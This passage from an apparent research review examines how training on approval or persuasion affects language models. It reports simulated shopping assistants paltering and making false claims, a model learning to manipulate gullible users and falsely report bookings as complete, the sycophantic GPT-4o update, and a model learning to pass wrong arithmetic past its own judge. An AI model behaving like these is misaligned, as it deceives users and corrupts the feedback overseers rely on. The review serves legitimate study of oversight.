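The model's quiz answers do differ from its claims in conversation, but this doesn't establish that the quiz answers are its beliefs. Both are outputs of the same network in different formats. Training rewarded the sales conversations and not the one-digit quiz answers, so it may have changed what the model says in sales conversations without changing how it answers the quiz. We would say that a person who answered truthfully in a quiz and falsely to a customer was lying or bullshitting, because we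 assume that a single set of beliefs lies behind both answers. A small language model may not have one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index suits only fairly simple tasks. The quiz also allowed only yes or no, even when the record left a feature unspecified and the right answer was that nobody could tell.

The index is weaker still when beliefs barely vary. Liang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants with various jobs answer questions. The models' indexes were 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. But this calculation used only scenarios whose instructions mentioned a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks, and recorded whether the answer disclosed it. Because the drawbacks are in the instructions, a model should believe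 in nearly all of them, so its disclosures can hardly vary with its beliefs. Even a model that usually disclosed the drawbacks could then have an index close to 1. The published correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 also look ten times too large, since the formula would turn them into indexes of 0.52 and 0.87.

The shopping experiment shows that rewarding immediate satisfaction can make a model's claims depend much less on information it has, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be in commercial assistants. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on one reward in one kind of conversation, whereas developers of commercial assistants combine many rewards, some of which penalise false claims.

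### True statements that mislead

The vacuum cleaner question comes from this experiment. In the original scenario, the customer required a HEPA filter. Two vacuums had one, but the filter was unspecified in the record for a cheaper $268 vacuum. Before training, Llama-3-8b named the two with HEPA filters and noted that the cheaper one cost $302. After training, it recommended the $268 vacuum as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless and good value, without mentioning that its filter was unspecified.

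Liang and colleagues present this as paltering, although the answer also calls the vacuum cleaner a popular choice, which the record doesn't support. They had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, label answers for paltering, unverified claims, "weasel words" such as vague qualifiers, and empty rhetoric. They report that paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6% in the shopping task. The habit carried over only weakly to other subjects, with increases of 8–10% on BullshitEval and 4–10% on questions about politics.

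To see which faults did the most harm, the researchers compared the labels with the value of the customer's purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. With the other three labels held fixed, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

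A loss of 0.89 is almost as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying the wrong product. However, the calculation included only the four labels, not whether the cheapest product had the feature. An assistant has more reason to palter when that product lacks the feature, so some of the loss may come from these harder situations rather than from the paltering itself.

The labels are also unreliable. When 1,200 people judged a sample of 30 BullshitEval answers, with ten people judging each answer for each fault, they hardly agreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.11 for paltering and at most 0.18 for any fault. O3-mini's label for paltering matched the majority's in 70% of cases. In a second study, people who had read o3-mini's reasons nearly always accepted its labels, but Liang and colleagues concede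 that the reasons probably influenced them. This disagreement affects the findings about paltering more than the table of claims, because it is much easier to tell whether an answer claims a feature than whether it misleads by omission.

Instructions, as well as feedback training, can produce such answers. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to act as a car salesperson selling a used car with engine misfires, it disclosed the misfires but suggested that they might be "an easy fix for someone handy with cars". Instructions to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's increased all four faults. By contrast, the shopping assistant had instructions to help customers decide, so the pressure to recommend the wrong vacuum cleaner came from the training.

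### Feedback after the parcel arrives

If customers approve of false claims because they haven't yet discovered the truth, one remedy is to ask for their ratings later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues point out that a customer who rates a chat is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. If the customer gives the rating after receiving the product, the assistant's earlier claims can't change what they received.

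Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice could harm them, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. The AI customer talked to the assistant and chose a product, then a language model judged whether the product met the requirement. The customer compared the two shops only after that. The simulation may make mistakes, but as long as it doesn't use the assistant's sales talk as evidence, the assistant can't get a better rating by distorting the simulation.

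Some advice has consequences that unfold over a longer time, and the paper gives a bound on what an evaluator misses by looking only $N$ steps ahead. If each further step of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by $\gamma$, a number below 1, and the value of a single step can vary by at most $R$, then the error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, looking 10 steps ahead could leave an error of about 3.1, while looking 50 steps ahead leaves less than 0.05. A single step is enough for a vacuum cleaner.

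In simulated shopping, Llama-2-7b trained on immediate ratings earned an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases were worth −0.71 on average. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the purchases were worth 0.18. Using the assistant's own model to simulate the outcomes worked almost as well, with purchases worth 0.12 on average.

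The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people, who shopped for products that had to meet a given requirement. The participants picked questions from a menu and received answers the researchers had generated in advance. Each participant rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
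|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People acted on the first model's misleading answers, even though all its training feedback came from an AI customer. This is the best evidence from the shopping research that what a model learns from an AI judge can also mislead people. But the participants had no money at stake and spent about five minutes on the task. The study also had no group using the model from before training, so it can't show how much of the harm the training added.

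The first row of the table is perhaps the most useful for a developer. Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, so the misleading one gained almost no approval from its false claims. In the simulation, it gained a great deal. Either the AI customer was easier to please with promises than people are, or the results differ because the two tests used different models and training methods.

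Hindsight works well in shopping because a product either has the feature or lacks it, and the customer soon finds out. The consequences of medical or career advice take longer to appear and are harder to simulate. Even in shopping, hindsight reveals only some mistakes. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so if the assistant had wrongly told a customer that no product was suitable, the customer would never have discovered the error.

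## Training on users' reactions and training to persuade

The customers in the shopping experiments rewarded false claims because they couldn't see the product records. Users who rate a chatbot may reward a bad answer even when they could have known better, because they have a personal stake in it. Unlike an annotator grading advice about heavy drinking, the person who asked for the advice may be hoping for permission to carry on, and may click the thumbs-up out of relief if the chatbot gives it.

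Users' messages may also reveal their opinions, their moods and how easily other people sway them. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will grade its answer, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, so training on annotators' ratings can teach it only habits that work on annotators in general. Training on users' ratings, however, can teach it to recognise the people who will reward a bad answer and to give bad answers only to them.

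Suppose that 2% of users approve of 90% of answers that encourage a harmful habit and 30% of honest answers, while the other 98% approve of 10% of the encouraging answers and 70% of the honest ones. If a model must treat all users alike, honest answers get 69.2% approval and encouraging ones get 11.6%, so training favours honesty. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 70.4% by encouraging only the 2%. The gain is just 1.2 percentage points, but approval among the other 98% doesn't fall, and a developer watching average approval would hardly notice the change.

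### Simulated users, some of them easily led

Williams and colleagues tested this in simulation, with other language models playing the users and supplying the ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a form of feedback training that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. After each round of conversations, training made approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the updated model was used for the next round.

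There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, modelled on therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the assistant supported them. In the second, users asked political questions and approved when the assistant agreed with them. In the third, users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying a first cigarette, and rated the assistant more highly if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. In the fourth, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned the error.

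Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behaviour in all four. The booking conversations are the most relevant to whether a model learns to convince people rather than be correct. The trained assistant often falsely told users that the booking had gone through. It also sometimes asked for more details as if it hadn't tried yet, or cast doubt on the plan, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Like the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained, it had been given the relevant fact, so ignorance can't explain the false claims.

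The researchers then made most of the users in the therapy conversations sensible. They had another model write a short background for each user, implying either that the user was gullible and over-dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful plans. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one test, two users had almost identical backgrounds apart from these traits, and the same model encouraged only the gullible one. The effect persisted when the backgrounds no longer mentioned gullibility.

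Unlike the behavior of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the trained model's answers depended on who the user was. Training could produce this pattern by linking certain details in a user's background to the kind of answer that had earned approval after similar details. The model wouldn't need to estimate what the user believed or could come to believe, although a person who behaved this way would be assessing the audience.

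Williams and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by giving the trained model a private space to reason in before it answered. The model nearly always wrote that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, and quite often it added that it should manipulate or deceive the user for that purpose. They don't treat this as proof of intent, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The model hadn't written out any reasoning during training, so it may have learned to give harmful advice first and produced the justifications only later.

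Ordinary safety checks did poorly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were gullible, the model scored the same as before. Adding conventional safety data to each training round had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this could stop the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the second model to recognise as harmful.

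The users were all simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when users are susceptible, but not how common such users are. It also provides more evidence about harmful encouragement than about false answers, which only the booking conversations tested directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a commercial assistant trained partly on users' ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

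OpenAI used users' clicks as a reward in training and also ran A/B tests before the release. Such tests give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. But a model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether people are pleased, so the A/B tests could not expose a fault caused by training on users' approval.

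Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would give testers' impressions more weight.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Its account supports the worry about user feedback but doesn't isolate the cause, because it doesn't compare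 versions of the model trained with and without the ratings.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This approach resembles the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested, and neither can correct mistakes that users never discover.

### Rewarding changes of opinion

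Rewarding a model for users' approval is different from rewarding it for persuading them, because a user may enjoy a conversation that doesn't change his opinions, or change his mind after one he disliked. Researchers who study persuasion by language models usually tell the model to persuade, and a few also train it on how much people's opinions change. Both situations differ from that of an ordinary assistant, which has learned from approval and is answering a question. A persuasive response to an instruction to persuade doesn't show whether the model would have tried to persuade anyone without being told to.

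In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular view. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the view from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

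Researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Unlike reinforcement learning, this doesn't change the model's parameters, but it still favours replies that the reward model scores highly.

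Imitating successful conversations made no clear difference to persuasion. Selecting replies increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points on average. It raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, gained only about 0.6 points.

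Instructions mattered about as much. A model told to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from research on human persuasion, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

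The claims were mostly accurate. A language model with web access, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of 466,769 claims to be more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Open models imitate successful conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
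| A reward model selects open models' replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| GPT-4o version of March 2025 replaces that of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Similarly, instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary training, since OpenAI was presumably not training GPT-4o to change British voters' minds. Later training made the model more persuasive on request, but less accurate when it was persuading. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the two versions for outsiders to tell which part of the training caused this. Both versions were following the researchers' instructions, so the comparison measures a change in ability rather than in what the model does unprompted.

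The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They also found that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims gets more of them wrong, and the extra claims persuade people whether or not they are true. If so, rewarding persuasion can reduce accuracy even when the reward doesn't favour false claims over true ones.

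Information about the listener helped surprisingly little. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also trained them on personal details such as age and political party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

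Distinguishing between simulated users mattered more in the therapy conversations because those users wanted opposite things. One group rewarded encouragement and the other rewarded sound advice, so a model that couldn't distinguish them couldn't satisfy both. In the political conversations, the argument that worked best on one person probably worked fairly well on most others, so adapting it to each user would have helped little.

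### Arguing for right and wrong quiz answers

Political opinions often have no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to say whether a persuaded listener is better or worse informed. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by using a quiz. Each participant answered ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned, through a hidden label, to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers could earn money by answering correctly, and human persuaders by getting them to choose the assigned answer.

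The share of questions answered correctly was as follows:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for right answers or wrong ones. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by slightly more percentage points than its arguments for right answers raised it. But people working alone already got 70% right, so they had many more right answers to lose than errors to correct. As a share of the answers they could change, Claude's arguments for right answers were more effective. They prevented about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made, while its arguments for wrong answers spoiled about 22% of the answers people would have got right.

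The quiz was designed so that Claude would argue for an answer whether or not it was true. It therefore shows how well the model could persuade people when assigned that role. The quiz taker also had to judge without hearing an opponent argue for the other answer.

Quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, whereas its success in arguing for right answers didn't fall significantly. When someone remained at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its advice less often afterwards. DeepSeek v3's success declined similarly in a follow-up, but human persuaders' success didn't. These exploratory analyses suggest that people can learn to discount an unreliable model when they know some of the answers themselves. Users who ask a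 chatbot about things they don't know have fewer chances to notice its errors.

### Debating champions and fundraisers

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online participants. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

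The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political conversation did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the model that had outperformed them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

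The models' advantage over the coached debaters did disappear when they were held to similar limits on length and speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

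Listeners hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Evaluators like these can't protect a training process from false claims, because their approval would contain almost no information about which claims were false.

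The models were also better than human persuaders at changing behaviour. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a second decision about donating.

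### Expressions of trust on a debating forum

Models may also persuade through how they address people. Dönmez and Falenska (2025) studied this in *I understand your perspective*, drawing on Habermas's theory of communicative action. They took posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Three older models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote replies to the same posts. Programs labelled each reply for nine "social dimensions", such as conveying knowledge, showing trust and pointing out similarities.

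Among human replies, those that had changed someone's mind were more likely to convey knowledge and similarity. The models' replies conveyed less of both, but nearly all expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Dönmez and Falenska then showed people 100 pairs of replies, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from a human who had changed the poster's mind. In 83% of the pairs, most readers thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to succeed.

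These readers were guessing how someone else would react. The human replies had changed the poster's mind, but nobody knows whether GPT-3.5's would have, so the experiment shows more about which replies readers approve of than about which ones persuade. The readers preferred GPT-3.5's replies by a similar margin whether the human reply relied on knowledge or on trust, which makes it unclear whether expressions of trust explain their choice.

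A program that labels phrases also can't detect whether a model is trying to reach an understanding or secretly pursuing an effect, the distinction Habermas draws. That depends on what the model would do if challenged and what it is hiding. Dönmez and Falenska suggest that training on human preferences teaches models these ways of addressing people, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. Their prompt also asked each model to change the poster's view, so the instruction could account for some of what they found.

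In a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, likely voters changed their opinions after talking to a model that nobody had told to persuade them. Ordinary answers can therefore have persuasive effects. But information can change what people believe without any intent to persuade, as a timetable does, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was trying to change the voters' opinions.

### When accurate evidence does the persuading

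Persuasion doesn't always come at the expense of accuracy, because informing people can often convince them of something true. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the facts favour one side. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. In one experiment the instructions allowed GPT-4o to lie, and in another they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as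 follows:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When GPT-4o could lie, it promoted the theories about as well as it refuted them. Requiring it to be accurate made it much worse at promoting them but hardly affected how well it refuted them. One reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to defend a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it had begun listing accurate facts. Even when it did defend the theory, its effect was about a third smaller than when it could lie.

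These results differ from the finding that fabricated information made a model no more persuasive about politics, probably because the subjects are different. Most policy questions have real evidence on both sides, so a model can make a strong case without inventing anything. A model arguing for a false conspiracy theory has few supporting facts to use, so forbidding falsehoods takes away much of its material.

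The model could still mislead some people with accurate statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Belief in the theories rose even in the conversations with the most accurate claims. Liang and colleagues found the same tactic, called paltering, in their shopping assistants. A fact-checker who approved every sentence would have missed it, so rewarding accurate claims would not by itself make a model aim to inform people.

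In a final experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When told to defend the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always did, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in its favour were false. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and participants' belief fell by an average of 14 points.

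The other persuasion experiments mainly measured how well models followed an instruction to persuade. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow its instruction to persuade, so its behaviour gives some evidence of the habits it learned in training, which here favoured accuracy over the effect the researchers had asked for. Those habits may be narrow, however. OpenAI could have trained the model specifically to refuse to promote conspiracy theories, in which case it might still have argued for a wrong quiz answer or told a customer that a vacuum cleaner had a filter it lacked.

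## When convincing a judge requires being right

GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments. Rewarding a model for being believed doesn't impose that rule, but it could have a similar effect if judges were hard to convince of false claims. The approval identity implies that training a model to be believed also trains it to be correct only if the judge keeps rejecting wrong answers while the model learns what the judge accepts.

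### A model that grades its own arithmetic

In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Zhou tested this by having Qwen3-4B, a small open model, judge its own answers to school mathematics problems. The model answered each problem four times, then accepted or rejected the answers without seeing the solutions. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 new problems, up from 72% before training, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

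Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and requiring a fixed answer format, so that the model would have many wrong answers to pass off as correct. When Zhou let the model reason, on a related set of problems, its accuracy started at 84%, and after training its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 points. The judge was not much better at rejecting wrong answers, since it still accepted 54% of them, but there were fewer to accept.

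To test whether the reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training but rewarded exact matches with the known solution instead. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

The wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training. In one of the three runs, the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted changed as follows:

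| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The model had therefore learned to exploit more than a quirk of its own judgment. Length doesn't explain the change, because the wrong answers accepted after training, which were tidy solutions with bad arithmetic, were shorter on average than those accepted before. Adding judges didn't solve the problem. When Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted far more wrong answers than before.

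### Answering before comparing

Zhou then tried telling the judge to work out the problem itself and to reject the answer if in doubt. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. What worked was to change the order of the steps:

1. The judge reads the problem, with the model's answer still in view.
2. The judge writes down an answer of its own.
3. The judge compares the two and accepts the model's answer only if they match.

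The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, but that test used 128 problems, so the figure represents about one wrong answer. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had finished gave the same rate on all 1,319 problems, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

A short derivation explains why this works. Let $A$ be the model's answer and $S$ the judge's own. The judge accepts only if $S = A$. If $A$ is wrong and $S$ matches it, then $S$ must be wrong too, so the false-positive rate $f$ satisfies

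$$f = \Pr(S = A \mid A \text{ wrong}) \;\le\; \Pr(S \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the model got wrong. Zhou calls this the independence bound. The inequality would hold even for a judge that copied the model's answer, but that judge would be wrong whenever the model was, and the ceiling would be 100%. If the judge reaches its answer independently, $s$ depends only on how good the judge is at those problems, and the model can't lower it by presenting its answer more persuasively.

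Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate could be at most about 7%. The actual rate was lower because a mistaken judge accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake as the model, and an arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so the false-positive rate equals the judge's error rate. The reward models that Wen and colleagues trained never saw the stories. If they had been forced to answer first, they would mostly have been guessing, and would have accepted about half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones. The model would have learned nothing about the stories from these verdicts, but arguing better would no longer have increased its reward.

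Zhou also trained the model with rewards from the judge that answered first. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the model could no longer earn reward with convincing errors. But its accuracy at arithmetic stayed roughly flat over two short rounds of training.

Zhou attributes the lower false-positive rate to the judge's independence from the answer it was judging. Having room to reason may also have helped. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, in a format that put its score before its explanation, so it may have had little chance to reason before scoring. The judge that answered each problem before judging got 97% right, while the same model had got less than a third right in the restricted answer format, evidently because it could now do the working that the restricted format had prevented.

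Something similar may happen with people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued for true and false answers. Listeners with little confidence in their own answer found both kinds of argument equally persuasive, but listeners who were already confident of the truth were harder to talk out of it. As with Zhou's judge, a listener's own answer helps only if it is right. Participants were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

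### A judge that can't solve the problem

Asking a weak judge to sketch its own solution before judging others can make it worse. In a programming test, Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and had a judge pick the one it rated highest. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters approved a share of the chosen programs that was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When this judge sketched its own solution first, the gap grew to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, sketching a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

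Another weakness of the bound is that $s$ covers only the problems the model got wrong, so it will be lower than the judge's overall accuracy if the model and the judge struggle with the same problems. A model trained on this reward could then increase its reward by learning the judge's mistakes. Like verifiable rewards, the method also needs answers that a program can compare.

A judge that solves 93% of the problems could supply the answers for training a model that solves 20%. Developers need help most when the model is more capable than the judge, and the independence bound guarantees little in that case.

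Training against a judge does not always inflate its verdicts. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy, but in the other two it didn't rise. Zhou then repeated three of the five runs with a judge that answered first, and acceptance stayed in line with accuracy each time. One of those three had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge, so only the other two are evidence that answering first prevented inflation.

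### Two debaters and a hidden story

A judge who can't find the answer alone might still recognise it after hearing both sides. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed training models through debate. Two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

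Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both arrangements on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters and the single adviser had the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. A program marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer at these rates:

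| | Language model as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The researchers next made the speakers more persuasive. One model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which also had no access to the story and wasn't told which answer was right, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

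When models were selected for persuasiveness in debates, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Single advisers selected the same way improved more at defending wrong ones, so the difference came from the setting. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier feedback training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, which left them more room to improve at the latter. In a debate, an opponent could expose the flaws in a more persuasive wrong argument, but a judge questioning a single adviser often couldn't.

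Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of those made with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. The adviser quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. Asking questions does little to expose this tactic, called paltering, because an adviser hiding a passage looks much like one with nothing to hide. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. The most common fault in the debates that judges got wrong was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

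Verified quotations also seem to have helped accuracy more than the debaters' arguments did. Removing the quotations made a language model judge less accurate in both arrangements, while removing the arguments and keeping the quotations made it more accurate. On balance, then, the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues concede that without the quotation checker, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was true.

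### When the judge can see everything

Debate did less well outside the reading task. Khan and colleagues tested it on ten sets of questions, with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters and no information hidden from the judge. GPT-4 was usually more accurate answering alone than judging a debate. The exception was a set about common misconceptions.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which the researchers acknowledge is a low bar. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, judges were also usually more accurate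 with debate than when answering alone, though giving them the article worked better still. When the judge had all the information, debate helped slightly or not at all.

Pointing out an error doesn't help a judge who can't follow the explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Eleven of the mistakes came from the judge's faulty logic, and often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

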